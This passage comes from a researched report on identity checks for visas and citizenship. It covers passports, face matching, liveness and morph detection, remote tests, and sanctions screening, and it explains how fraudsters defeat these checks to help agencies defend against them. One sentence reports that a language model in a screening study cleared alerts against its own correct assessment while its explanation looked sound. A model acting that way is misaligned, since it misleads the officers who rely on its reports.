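Sweden tries to close this gap by asking how the foreign country issued the passport. The Local, an English-language news site in Sweden, quoted a legal position paper that the Swedish Migration Agency wrote in 2021 and updated in 2023. Under the paper's rule, a document issued without the applicant appearing in person, "either when applying for the document or when it is issued", normally cannot prove identity on its own. A renewal can count as a personal appearance if the authorities checked the photograph or other biometric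 data.

The rule affected people whom nobody appeared to suspect of fraud. The agency gave a British applicant three weeks to send other identity documents because her renewed passport had come by post. She could not send a national identity card, because Britain has none, and she had no Swedish relative to vouch for her in person, which was the other route. Seven more British citizens, an Irish citizen, a Bangladeshi and a Ugandan told The Local that they had received similar letters. The Bangladeshi had applied in person at his embassy and received only the finished passport by post, so on one natural reading of the rule his passport should have counted.

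Britain, Ireland and New Zealand don't normally require adults to apply in person for a first passport. Britain instead asks a passport holder who has known the applicant for at least two years to vouch for them, and sometimes interviews the applicant. The Local concluded that neither first passports nor renewals from these countries would meet Sweden's criteria. If so, the rule flags all holders of these passports, honest or not, and a flag is almost no evidence that an applicant lied.

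Most of the British applicants The Local knew of eventually convinced the agency. One emailed a picture of an expired passport, which is much weaker evidence than the valid passport the agency had rejected. Another sent a Swedish identity card they had held for 20 years. The Irish applicant's embassy vouched for him, which amounts to asking the issuer directly. The Ugandan applied for the same passport again and collected it in person.

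Applicants who cannot prove their identity can still become Swedish citizens, but since June 2026 they have needed ten years' residence instead of the usual eight, according to the Swedish Migration Agency's *How do you become a Swedish citizen?* (2026).

### Sweden's identity checks in person

In January 2025 the Swedish government told the Swedish Migration Agency to do more to keep people with false identities, or who posed a security risk, from becoming citizens. The agency decided that applicants for citizenship would normally have to appear in person, so that staff could compare them with their documents. Certified examiners would check passports and identity cards that lack biometric data. Staff would also ask applicants more questions, search more registers and hold more interviews. Oskar Ekblad, the official in charge, argued that citizenship decisions had to be right because Sweden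 could not revoke citizenship.

The new requirement applied from the start of April, before the agency had the legal directive it needed to summon people. The Local found that the agency approved six ordinary naturalisations that month, down from 3,234 in March. The agency had planned to exempt some nationalities with biometric passports, who would confirm their identity through an app, but the technology was not ready. The agency cut its forecast for completed citizenship cases in 2025 from 87,000 to 64,000.

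| Year | Citizenship applications received | Citizenships granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58,400 | 68,200 |
| 2024 | 50,000 | 65,600 |
| 2025 | 41,000 | 38,800 |

The number of citizenships granted fell by 26,800, or 41%, in 2025, mainly because of the extra security steps, according to the agency. The agency did not report in either of its accounts how many false identities the checks had exposed, so it is impossible to say whether the delay was worth it. A visit can expose someone using another person's passport, but it is much less effective against someone who obtained a passport under an invented name, because the face in the passport is their own.

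Much of April's collapse happened because the agency introduced the check before it could invite anyone to attend. It might have been better to sign the directive and finish the exemption before making the visit compulsory.

### Bank statements, diplomas and police certificates

Most bank statements, diplomas and police certificates reach an agency as ordinary paper or unsigned files, although the technology to sign them exists. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025) describes a standard for signing PDF files, and in 2021 Printed Electronics Now reported that ICAO had adapted its digital seal, a signed barcode, for vaccination and test certificates. But a signature is useful only if the agency knows which public key belongs to which issuer. Banks, universities and police forces have no shared directory of keys like the one for passports, and a forger could create a valid key for a fictitious college.

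An official can ask the issuer whether it produced the document and whether the details match its records. The official should look up the issuer's contact details independently, because a forger can print an accomplice's telephone number on a letter. A bank will usually need the customer's consent before it replies. Asking for the record itself is better than asking whether the document looks right, since a clerk who glances at a good forgery may confirm it.

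Asking issuers to confirm documents can greatly reduce the number of false accusations. In the earlier example, a check flagged 3,920 of 100,000 files, of which 950 were fraudulent. Suppose the agency asks issuers about all the flagged files, and the issuers fail to find 2% of genuine documents and correctly deny 95% of forged ones. About 902 fraudulent files and 59 honest ones would remain flagged, so 94% of the flags would be correct instead of 24%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the reason for the first flag does not also make the issuer's records less reliable. That may not be true of a small university in a country at war, if the software flags its diplomas as unfamiliar and its archive has burned down.

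An issuer's failure to reply is weak evidence of fraud, and even a "no record" answer may reflect a different spelling of a name. A confirmation can also be wrong if the applicant has bribed a clerk. Querying the issuer can also endanger refugees, because a request to the police of the country they fled may reveal where they are.

Sweden's citizenship checks show how much easier it is to query authorities at home than abroad. The Swedish Migration Agency checks applicants for debts and criminal records in Sweden by getting information directly from the country's debt enforcement authority, police and security service. Since June 2026 it has also had to consider applicants' conduct in other countries, for which it depends on what they disclose and on any other information in the case, such as reports from third parties.

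### Supporters whom nobody could verify

The three US humanitarian parole programmes relied on supporters in the United States, and the government already held many of the records needed to check them. But USCIS reviewers could not verify supporters who were US citizens and had never filed anything with the agency. According to Gambler, reviewers generally confirmed them anyway. GAO found that DHS had granted parole to about 774,000 people under the programmes by September 2024.

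USCIS's fraud unit began receiving referrals of suspected fraud in autumn 2022, but it did not analyse the 2.6 million supporter applications until early 2024. Filers had used the details of dead people, including Elvis Presley, whose Social Security number appeared in several applications. Other Social Security numbers, phone numbers and addresses appeared hundreds of times. A USCIS report of July 2024 found that the case management system had no automated way to prevent or detect this kind of fraud. Some people had opened several accounts with slightly different personal details. Reviewers also had limited access to the databases they needed to check criminal records and confirm citizens' identities.

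These checks would not have required advanced AI, because ordinary software can compare a Social Security number with a list of deaths and count how often each address appears. Another agency of the same government issues US passports, so reviewers with access to its records could have looked up the passports that filers attached. The fraud unit found the pattern once it searched all the files together, but by then many of the migrants had arrived.

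A match would still have needed a closer look, because an honest supporter who mistypes one digit may enter a dead person's number, and a church that helps many families may use the same address each time. An automatic request to correct the number would have given honest supporters a chance to explain without letting the application through.

GAO recommended that USCIS prepare a plan of basic antifraud controls for new or changed programmes, and DHS promised one by September 2026. DHS rejected a recommendation to record the lessons of the parole programmes and apply them elsewhere, because it thought ending the programmes was enough.

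### Signatures that must last ten years

A passport's signature has to resist forgery for as long as the passport is valid, often ten years. ICAO suggests that a country use each document-signing key for at most three months, but the matching certificate must stay valid for up to ten years and three months, as *Encryption and encoding of facial images* (2022) explains. According to Secure Identity Alliance, a country's master key can cover up to five years of document signing. Passport readers may therefore depend on a single master key for about fifteen years.

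On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods.

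Passport chips use the signature methods RSA and ECDSA, and it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect either. If someone learned to forge a country's signature, they could put any name and face on a chip and pass the signature check. The anti-copy tests would not help, because the forger could create a new key for the chip and sign that too.

The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. A country cannot update the passports people already carry. A ten-year passport issued in December 2026 with a vulnerable signature will remain in circulation until December 2036.

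Preparations for new signatures were at an early stage even before the announcement. *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) covered 24 major agencies. The research organisation MITRE found that products already offered post-quantum key exchange, which protects communications, but lagged behind on signatures, which passports depend on (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). In September 2026 the German company G+D was still working on quantum-resistant identity chips through an EU research project (Jadhav, 2026, *G+D advances post-quantum identity cards through EU research project*).

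If a passport signature method became unsafe, agencies would have to treat the affected chips as unsigned. They could examine the booklets physically and ask the issuing country whether it issued that passport number to that person with that photograph. These queries would not rely on the broken signature, but they would be slow and would delay honest holders of older passports. Agencies can prepare by recording the signature method of each passport they accept, so that they know which files to check again.

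## Checking that the applicant is the person on the document

An impostor can present a passport with a valid chip, so agencies usually compare the applicant's face with the photograph in the document. At a counter, an officer can see that the face belongs to the person standing there. When people apply from home, software also has to check that a live person is in front of a real camera, which gives impostors several new ways to cheat.

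### Comparing two faces

Face comparison software uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The software then scores how similar the two lists are, and the applicant passes if the score is above a threshold.

A genuine applicant can get a low face-match score. Ngan and Grother (2025) list ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality among the causes in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More than one of these may affect a comparison between a selfie and a nine-year-old passport photograph. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to run the software on their own photographs, taken in their own conditions, to learn which scores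 are normal.

In the first phase of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a DHS test of commercial products, 16 systems compared selfies with photographs on identity documents. Ten met all the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

But impostors look for a passport whose holder is of the same sex and similar age and appearance, often a relative. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reported that the median system wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random pairs. A product that accepts one random impostor in 10,000 might therefore accept about one in 900 who are demographically similar to the holder, and probably more among siblings. Only one system, Paravision's,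 wrongly accepted fewer than one in 10,000 demographically similar impostors.

### Liveness checks and the people they reject

A photograph of a face can match a document as well as the face itself does. An impostor can hold up a print, play a video of the holder on a tablet or wear a mask. Liveness checks look for signs of these tricks, known as presentation attacks. Passive checks analyse the selfie or video alone, while active checks require the person to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head.

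The rally's systems did worse at liveness detection than at comparing faces. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of 12 passive systems met the department's threshold for missed fraud. That system, also from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the threshold. One of these three accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

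The DHS-funded study *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these checks reject honest people. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers had their faces photographed on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All of them used an app that took the picture automatically, and about half also had pictures taken in office light and near darkness with a staff member guiding them. The researchers ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. A system met the study's benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone.

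| How the volunteers took the picture | Systems that met the benchmark | Estimated false-alarm rate of a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 (78%) | 1.4% |
| Office-level brightness, automatic capture, no guidance | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5.4% |

Some combinations of system, phone and lighting had much higher rejection rates than the averages. One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Another rejected 44% on the Samsung even in office light. Howard and colleagues estimated that results varied almost as much between phones as between vendors. An honest applicant's chance of failing therefore depends partly on their phone and lighting.

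The study included no attacks, so it cannot show which system is best overall, since a system could pass every honest user by accepting everything. Howard and colleagues also warned that an operator who gets many complaints may make a fragile system less strict, which would then miss more attacks even in good light.

Retrying in a brighter room can help an honest applicant pass, but retries also give an attacker more chances. If a system accepts 1.7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once. An agency should allow a few retries, with advice about lighting, and then offer an in-person appointment.

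### Live deepfakes

Injected video, like an injected document image, has none of the physical traces that reveal a print, a screen or a mask. The forger can feed in a recording of the holder, or use a face-swapping program to redraw their own face as the holder's, frame by frame. The swapped face blinks and turns when the forger does, so a request to turn the head may stop a recording but not a good live deepfake.

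Tests with physical fakes do not show how well a product detects injected images. NIST (2023) published a large evaluation of passive liveness software. ID R&D, a company that sells such software, pointed out that the evaluation covered printed photographs and masks but no injected images.

An agency can also protect the path between the camera and its own servers. Ngan and Grother suggest photo booths that send pictures directly to the agency and use cryptography to prevent tampering, or a secure phone app with defences against injection. The booth is safer because the forger owns the phone and can spend weeks modifying it in private.

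### Why a face morph matches two people

A face morph is a photograph blended from two faces so that both people match it. Suppose a wanted man blends his picture with that of an accomplice with a clean record. The accomplice applies for a passport with the blended photograph, and the country issues a genuine one. Both men can now use it. The passport chip's signature is valid, and the liveness check passes because a real person is in front of the camera.

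Geometry shows why a morph also passes the face comparison. Each face's list of numbers can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity score is commonly the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The arrows of two unrelated people are roughly at right angles, so their score is about 0. A perfect morph would lie halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, and score about 0.71 against both. If two people score c against each other, a halfway morph scores √((1 + c)/2) against each of them, so a morph of two people who look somewhat alike, with c = 0.2, would score about 0.77 against both.

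An agency has to set its threshold low enough to accept holders who have aged since the photograph was taken. At a threshold of 0.4, both men pass easily, and they would still pass with a much cruder morph. To stop the halfway morph, the agency would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, which would also reject many honest people with old photographs.

Better face comparison has hardly helped against morphs. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan showed that over seven years leading developers had greatly reduced how often their software fails to recognise genuine holders, but its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* also reported a hope at NIST that morphs may stop working if developers can get their software to tell twins apart. Both problems require the software to reject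 a face very similar to the right one.

Officers, like software, have difficulty detecting morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces. Ngan and Grother note that an alert official would probably notice a morph of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot. Free phone apps can make these blends. Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation, and the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

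### Detecting a morph with and without a trusted photograph

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, looking for traces of blending such as smudges around the irises, nostrils and lips or uneven skin texture. Like detectors of forged documents, it often performs very poorly on morphs made with programs not represented in its training data. A forger can also remove some of the traces by retouching the picture or printing and scanning it.

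A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one that the agency knows to be genuine, such as a picture from a border gate. It can check whether the two show exactly the same person, whatever program made the morph. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes an unusual method that blends the document photograph with the live one and measures how much their similarity changes. The change should stay within a normal range if both pictures show only the applicant, but look different if the document photograph also contains an accomplice's features.

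Ngan and Grother found differential detectors more consistent across morphing methods, including ones that NIST keeps secret from developers. According to Ngan's figures from May 2026, one of the leading detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. If 100 of 100,000 passports contained a morph, it would catch about 72 of them and flag 999 honest holders, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's ongoing test of these detectors, ranks them at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which is closer to what a busy office could handle.

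Ngan suggested running morph detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This is a sensible start because no honest traveller would be stopped, and the agency would get its first real estimate of how common morphs are.

After a flag, the guidance recommends a series of further checks:

- An officer looks for moles, scars or ear shapes that differ between the two photographs. A missing scar may simply mean that the injury came later.
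- If the applicant submitted a digital file, the officer inspects its hidden data, which sometimes names the editing program.
- Staff take a new, high-quality photograph and repeat the comparison. The new photograph should match the passport better than the hurried picture from the gate did, and a score that remains unusually low for a recent passport may indicate a morph.
- If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, the officer checks those, since countries often collect them in person.
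- An agency with a database of past applicants searches it for the suspect face. A morph may bring up two different people, each with a high but slightly reduced score.

When only a single-image detector has flagged a photograph, the procedure calls for rejecting the application and requesting a new, trusted picture. An immigration agency would do better to request the picture first, because a refusal can affect an applicant's later applications and the new photograph may settle the matter within minutes.

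Morph detection can also weaken other checks if an agency adds it carelessly. At automatic border gates, it increases the number of travellers who are wrongly turned away. Ngan and Grother mention that an agency might compensate by making face comparison less strict, which would let more ordinary impostors through. They also suggest that it could skip morph detection for passports from countries where staff take the photographs. This seems the better option as long as the agency's information about those countries is accurate.

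### Taking the photograph at the counter

A morph usually gets into a document because the applicant supplied the picture. If staff take the photograph and send it straight to the agency, the applicant cannot morph it. Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out at this stage to be among the most effective defences. To spare people long journeys, they suggest that vetted photographers at town halls or post offices could take the pictures. They trust unattended booths less, because someone could show the camera a morph on a tablet unless the booth has a good liveness check.

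A visa office can protect its own visas and residence cards this way, but a foreign passport contains whatever picture the issuing country accepted. If that picture is a morph, the applicant will match it at the counter, even if an officer compares the two carefully. The counter photograph still helps, because it gives a differential detector the trusted image it needs. It also ties the visa to one face, so if the accomplice later travels on the same passport, border officers can compare him with the photograph in the visa record, and he should not match.

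Morphed photographs are a reason for caution about passports that countries issue without seeing the applicant, and Sweden normally does not accept such passports as sufficient proof of identity. But comparing the passport photograph with one taken at the counter directly tests whether the photograph is a morph, and this is much easier for honest holders than having to produce other identity papers.

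### Stand-ins and Britain's remote English test

Some applicants send another person to an interview or a language test. Others attend themselves but get answers from a hidden helper, which a face check cannot detect. A check at the start of a session shows only who started it, so identity checks in a remote test have to continue until the end.

Britain is about to try this on a large scale. Many visa applicants must prove their English, and they now take approved tests under supervision. A notice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, counted 268 test centres in 142 countries. The ministry wants to replace these tests with its own remote test, which applicants could take in any secure location they choose. It estimated the contract's value at £816 million including tax.

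IELTS, the largest English testing service, withdrew its Home Office bid in March 2026. Its partners said that the remote testing plan relied on unproven technologies and practices, and that the most important tests should combine in-person supervision with digital security, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026). Stephenson, a Conservative member of parliament, wrote in *Britain should not gamble its borders on at home English tests* (2026) that Australian and Canadian immigration authorities had rejected fully remote tests. He also cited decisions by the accountancy body ACCA and the organisation behind the American law school admission test to stop remote exams because of cheating.

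The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told parliament that every way of running a test carries a risk of fraud. According to Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2026), he promised that, after up to 15 months of trials, there would be two identity checks, monitoring during the session, independent audits and "mystery shopping", in which testers pose as candidates. In a later answer he named impersonation as one of the main risks, and said he expected the test to be easier to reach, better protected against fraud and better value for money.

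Both sides have money at stake, because IELTS earns money from the present system, although it also gave up its chance of a very large contract, and the government expects to save money. None of these statements includes a measured rate of cheating for either kind of test. Supervision in a test centre does not always prevent cheating, since the mass accusations of 2014 followed cheating at in-person tests.

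The promised trials could supply the missing numbers if the mystery shopping includes paid impostors, injected deepfakes and hidden helpers, and if the Home Office publishes how many get through. The trials should also include honest people with old laptops and poor lighting, because most systems did badly in low light in the DHS study.

In late November 2026 the Home Office had not named a supplier and was still examining how bidders would verify identity, according to PrepEx, a test-preparation company that tracks the tender. In January the ministry had expected to introduce the test in late 2027 or early 2028.

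Whoever runs the test, the ministry could keep a photograph of each candidate taken during it and compare that with the applicant's face when they later attend a visa centre. This would catch an ordinary stand-in, whose face would not match the applicant's, but not a live deepfake that showed the applicant's own face during the test.

### Estimating age from a face

Some migrants arrive without any document, and officials may dispute whether they are children. Without a second picture of the same person, software can only estimate age from how old the face looks. The Independent's *Home Office pushed AI migrant age tool despite racial bias warnings* (2026) reported that the ministry went ahead with an age-estimation tool for people arriving in small boats, although internal reports and independent audits had found serious flaws. The tool sometimes classed teenagers as adults and was least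 accurate for people from sub-Saharan Africa. It could mistake a 14-year-old girl from the region for an adult. Sixty organisations asked the government to stop the rollout.

Most age disputes concern people close to 18, where an error of a year or two changes the legal result. A child whom officials treat as an adult may lose legal protections for children, so an age estimate near 18 should never settle whether someone is a child.

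### What happens when an agency combines checks

Most remote procedures check the document, compare the face and test for liveness, and an agency may add morph detection. Suppose that two checks miss shares A₁ and A₂ of fraudulent applicants and wrongly flag shares B₁ and B₂ of honest ones. If the agency flags everyone who fails either check, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, then

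share of fraud missed = A₁ × A₂

share of honest applicants flagged = 1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)

If two checks make independent errors, and each misses 10% of fraud and wrongly flags 3% of honest applicants, then flagging anyone who fails either check misses 1% of fraud but wrongly flags 5.9% of honest applicants.

The first formula often fails in practice because one trick can defeat several checks. A live deepfake is meant to beat face comparison and liveness detection together. A morphed photo in a genuine passport passes the chip check, the face comparison and the liveness check, so an agency that uses all three may be no safer against it than an agency that uses one. The table shows how much the results can change if the errors are not independent. It uses the same two checks and adds a rule that flags only applicants who fail both.

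| Rule | Fraud missed if errors are independent | Fraud missed at worst | Honest applicants flagged if errors are independent | Honest applicants flagged at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag anyone who fails either check | 1% | 10% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Flag only those who fail both checks | 19% | 20% | 0.09% | 3% |

If an agency flags everyone who fails either of two checks, a badly chosen second check can almost double the number of honest people flagged without catching any more fraud. The agency should therefore choose checks that fail for different reasons. Comparing the applicant's fingerprint with the one on the passport chip adds more protection against morphed photos than a second face comparison does. Similar tools can still complement each other if they make different mistakes. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* noted that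 combining several liveness algorithms improved the results in NIST's 2023 evaluation.

DHS tested more than 3,000 combinations of remote identity systems to see how whole chains of checks treat honest users. Only 5% of the combinations correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

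An agency can reduce this effect by giving applicants who fail a remote check an appointment. With the two checks above, about 5,900 of every 100,000 honest applicants would have to come in, and staff could clear most of them using a trusted photograph and the original document. Ngan and Grother describe a similar arrangement for suspected morphs, and note that it assumes people can easily reach an office. Applicants whose nearest consulate is in another country may have to fly there, and may need a visa to make the trip.

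## Matching names against watchlists and news reports

A genuine passport and a matching face show who an applicant is, but not whether a government has sanctioned them or a court has convicted them. Agencies therefore use watchlist screening, which compares an applicant's name and details with lists of sanctioned, wanted or politically exposed people. Politically exposed people hold or have held prominent public office, which gives them more chances to take bribes. An agency may also search for adverse media, meaning news reports or other public records that link a person to wrongdoing.

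Both searches start from a name, which is a poor way to identify someone because thousands of people may have the same name and one person's name may have several correct spellings. Banks must screen their customers in the same way, and regulators publish detailed accounts of banks' mistakes, so much of the evidence on how these searches fail comes from banking.

### From a name to an alert

A typical system works in six steps:

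1. The agency collects its lists. The United Nations, the European Union and individual governments publish sanctions lists, and suppliers combine them with others. OpenSanctions, one such supplier, draws on 293 sources from 45 jurisdictions, according to Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*.
2. Software cleans the names. It converts them to lower case, removes titles, accents and punctuation, and turns Cyrillic, Arabic and other scripts into Latin letters.
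3. The software looks in an index for entries that share fragments of the applicant's name, or a passport number. This is quicker than comparing the applicant with every entry in full.
4. It scores how similar the names are and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold.
5. It compares the applicant's birth date, nationality and other details with the entry.
6. An analyst clears the alert or passes it to an investigator.

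The simplest similarity score uses edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) gives the example of the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman, which Turkish speakers write as Abdurrahman. Without spaces and hyphens, the two spellings are "abdalrahman" and "abdurrahman". They differ by two substitutions, "u" for the second "a" and "r" for the "l", so the distance is 2. Each spelling has 11 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/11, or 82%. If the cleaning step had left two spaces in the first spelling, the distance would be 4 out of 13 characters and the similarity 69%.

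Hansen and Jansen are different surnames, but they differ by one letter in six and score 83%. On this measure, any threshold low enough to match the two spellings of Abdurrahman also matches Hansen with Jansen. Other measures have similar problems, including Jaro-Winkler, which gives extra weight to the start of a name, and Soundex, which compares how names sound. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the main American sanctions list, uses both in its public search tool, along with a newer algorithm.

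OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold for name matches because the facts differ from search to search. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search*, the manual for a commercial product, gives a default of 84%. An agency that uses a supplier's default also accepts the supplier's balance between missed matches and false alerts.

Birth dates separate most namesakes, but comparing them requires careful rules. Under the written policy in Huyut's study, an analyst could clear an alert if the customer's birth date conflicted with every date in the watchlist entry. A swapped day and month, or a year off by one, did not count as a conflict, because clerks make such mistakes. Sanctions entries may give several possible dates or a range of years, which some software cannot interpret, according to SentiLink's *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim and F. Mohamed have in common*.

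Smith and colleagues found two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons with the same name and country. OpenSanctions' matching software gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. Only their identity numbers, home districts and fathers' names showed that they were different people. An applicant who shares a name with a listed person can often clear up the confusion by providing such details, if asked.

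### How listed people avoid a match

Software that raises alerts on names alone does not compare birth dates when the name does not match, so a person on a watchlist can avoid an alert just by getting past the name comparison.

The easiest way to avoid a match is to use a variant spelling. This may require no forgery, because a genuine passport can show a different Latin spelling from the one on the list. Huyut ran invented customers through a standard fuzzy matcher with a threshold of 85%. It found every listed person who used their exact name or a listed alias. When names were given Turkish spellings, it found only 90.5% of listed people with Cyrillic names and 69% of those with Arabic-origin names. Adding a language model that turns each name into a list of numbers for comparison raised these figures to 96% and 74%. Huyut used ordinary Turkish spellings, so a person who tested different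 spellings might avoid a match more often.

In tests published in May 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found similar weaknesses in the sanctions screening systems that firms use. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the systems identified the right person in 90% of alerts on exact names and 75% of alerts on variant spellings. Some systems skipped one-word names or cut off long ones, and some gave a lower score to a name that carried a title. Some firms had to ask their supplier why a name had raised no alert.

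A legal change of name is harder to detect, because the applicant then has a genuine passport with a valid chip and their own photograph, while the sanctions entry still has the old name. An agency can ask for previous names, but a dishonest applicant may leave the box blank. Fingerprints, face, and date and place of birth usually stay the same, so an agency that holds earlier records can search them for these details as well.

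A second passport has a different number and nationality, and sometimes a different spelling of the holder's name. A different nationality should therefore never be enough to clear an alert, and Huyut's policy included that rule. But a discrepancy is not evidence of deceit, because many people change their names when they marry and, as de Blois points out in *The 3 Hallmarks of Robust Citizenship by Investment Due Diligence*, countries differ in how they use tribal and patrilineal names.

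A listed person can also act through a relative or a company. In *The Limitations of Automated Due Diligence for CBI-Applicants*, Files recalls a respectable applicant from Beirut whose brother was on the American sanctions list and had used the applicant's name on several front companies. A search for the applicant's name would not have found him on the list. An investigator has to find the companies and relatives first, usually while tracing the source of the applicant's money. The link does not show that the applicant knew what his brother had done.

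### What went wrong at Starling and Monzo

The failure at Starling, a British app-based bank, came from a wrong software setting, which better name matching would not have prevented. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the bank £29 million, reports that from July 2017 to January 2023 the software compared customers only with listed people who were British citizens or residents. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

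In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that the bank was screening only against people with links to the UK. From July 2022 to the end of January 2023 the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers, but Starling had no regular reports on alert numbers and no routine tests. When the bank corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million customers again, it received about 48,000 alerts.

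An immigration agency could easily repeat this failure by searching only entries with the applicant's declared nationality, which would miss listed people who applied on a second passport. At little expense, it could submit fictitious applications in listed people's names every day and investigate whenever one fails to raise an alert. The agency should also check that its lists are complete, since the FCA's 2026 review found errors and omissions in lists from outside suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026).

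Monzo, another app-based bank, stopped requiring customers to pass an address check in early 2019, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), which imposed a £21 million penalty. Some customers then gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The bank had dropped the check partly because about 20% of its existing customers had failed it, but the failure rate was 47% among customers it considered higher-risk. A failed check was therefore too weak a reason to refuse anyone, but a good reason to ask for proof of address. Monzo restored the check in July 2020.

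Immigration agencies usually have better data than this on the applicants themselves, because they see a passport and can often verify its chip. They are easier to deceive about sponsors, employers and addresses that someone has typed into a form. The false supporters in the American parole programmes got through in much the same way as the Monzo customers who gave Buckingham Palace as their address.

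Monzo also failed to deal with the alerts it received. At times it ignored adverse media about personal customers unless there was another warning sign, because so many of the hits were false. It had a backlog of customers flagged as possible politically exposed people, who could open accounts and move money while they waited for review. A similar backlog in a visa office would mostly harm honest people, because an applicant with an unresolved alert normally has to wait for a decision.

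### False alerts and the use of AI to clear them

SentiLink, which sells screening software, estimates that 98% to 99% of sanctions alerts are false. The company has an interest in a high figure, but the estimate is plausible because so few people are on the lists. The FCA did not publish how many of Starling's 48,000 alerts were correct, but even if 480 were, 99% would have been false. In the border agency's check of parole supporters, however, 72% of alerts were correct because true matches were common in that group.

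Three recent studies tested whether language models can tell true matches from false ones. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, ran the study whose task was closest to an analyst's job. He invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, some with variant names or slightly wrong birth dates. The rest included namesakes, people with similar surnames and ordinary members of the public. Three open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, then decided which alerts to clear under a written policy. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted.

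| How alerts were cleared | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent people sent to an investigator, per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 0% | 135.5 |
| Birth-date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The percentages cover only listed people who had raised an alert, and leave out 21 people because Huyut's software had given them the wrong kind of birth date. With those 21 included, the rule seemed to miss 1.8% of listed people, and the models looked about as safe as the rule. Huyut found the mistake because the rule simply applies the policy and so should not have missed anyone.

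Most of the work the models saved came from people who shared a listed person's birth date and had a similar surname. The rule had to send all of them to an investigator because it could not judge whether two surnames were really different. The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek usually treated a small error in a birth date as a conflict, although the policy said not to. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed the evidence correctly but cleared the alert anyway, so an officer who read only its explanation would have found the analysis sound.

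Huyut suggests using ordinary code to compare the dates and a model to judge only the names, but he did not test this combination. Staff would also need to review a sample of the alerts that the model cleared, to find matches it wrongly dismissed. The biggest losses came earlier, when fuzzy matching missed 31% of the listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. The model cannot recover these people, because it reviews only alerts and their names never raised one.

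Smith and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and OpenSanctions, tested matching methods on pairs of records that human analysts had already judged. The pairs were hard to judge because an earlier step had removed the obvious non-matches. OpenSanctions' rule-based software missed 0.6% of true matches but wrongly joined about 62% of the pairs that belonged to different people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 0.9% and wrongly joined 4%. The researchers did not test deliberate evasion. A third of their pairs came from automatic merges, which inflated every method's overall score.

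Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, reported that language models produced 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones than the best fuzzy method. The two Federal Reserve researchers tested company names and street addresses from ten mostly Western countries, so their result provides little evidence about personal names from other scripts. The models were more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, which is a serious drawback for card payments but not for visa applications that take weeks.

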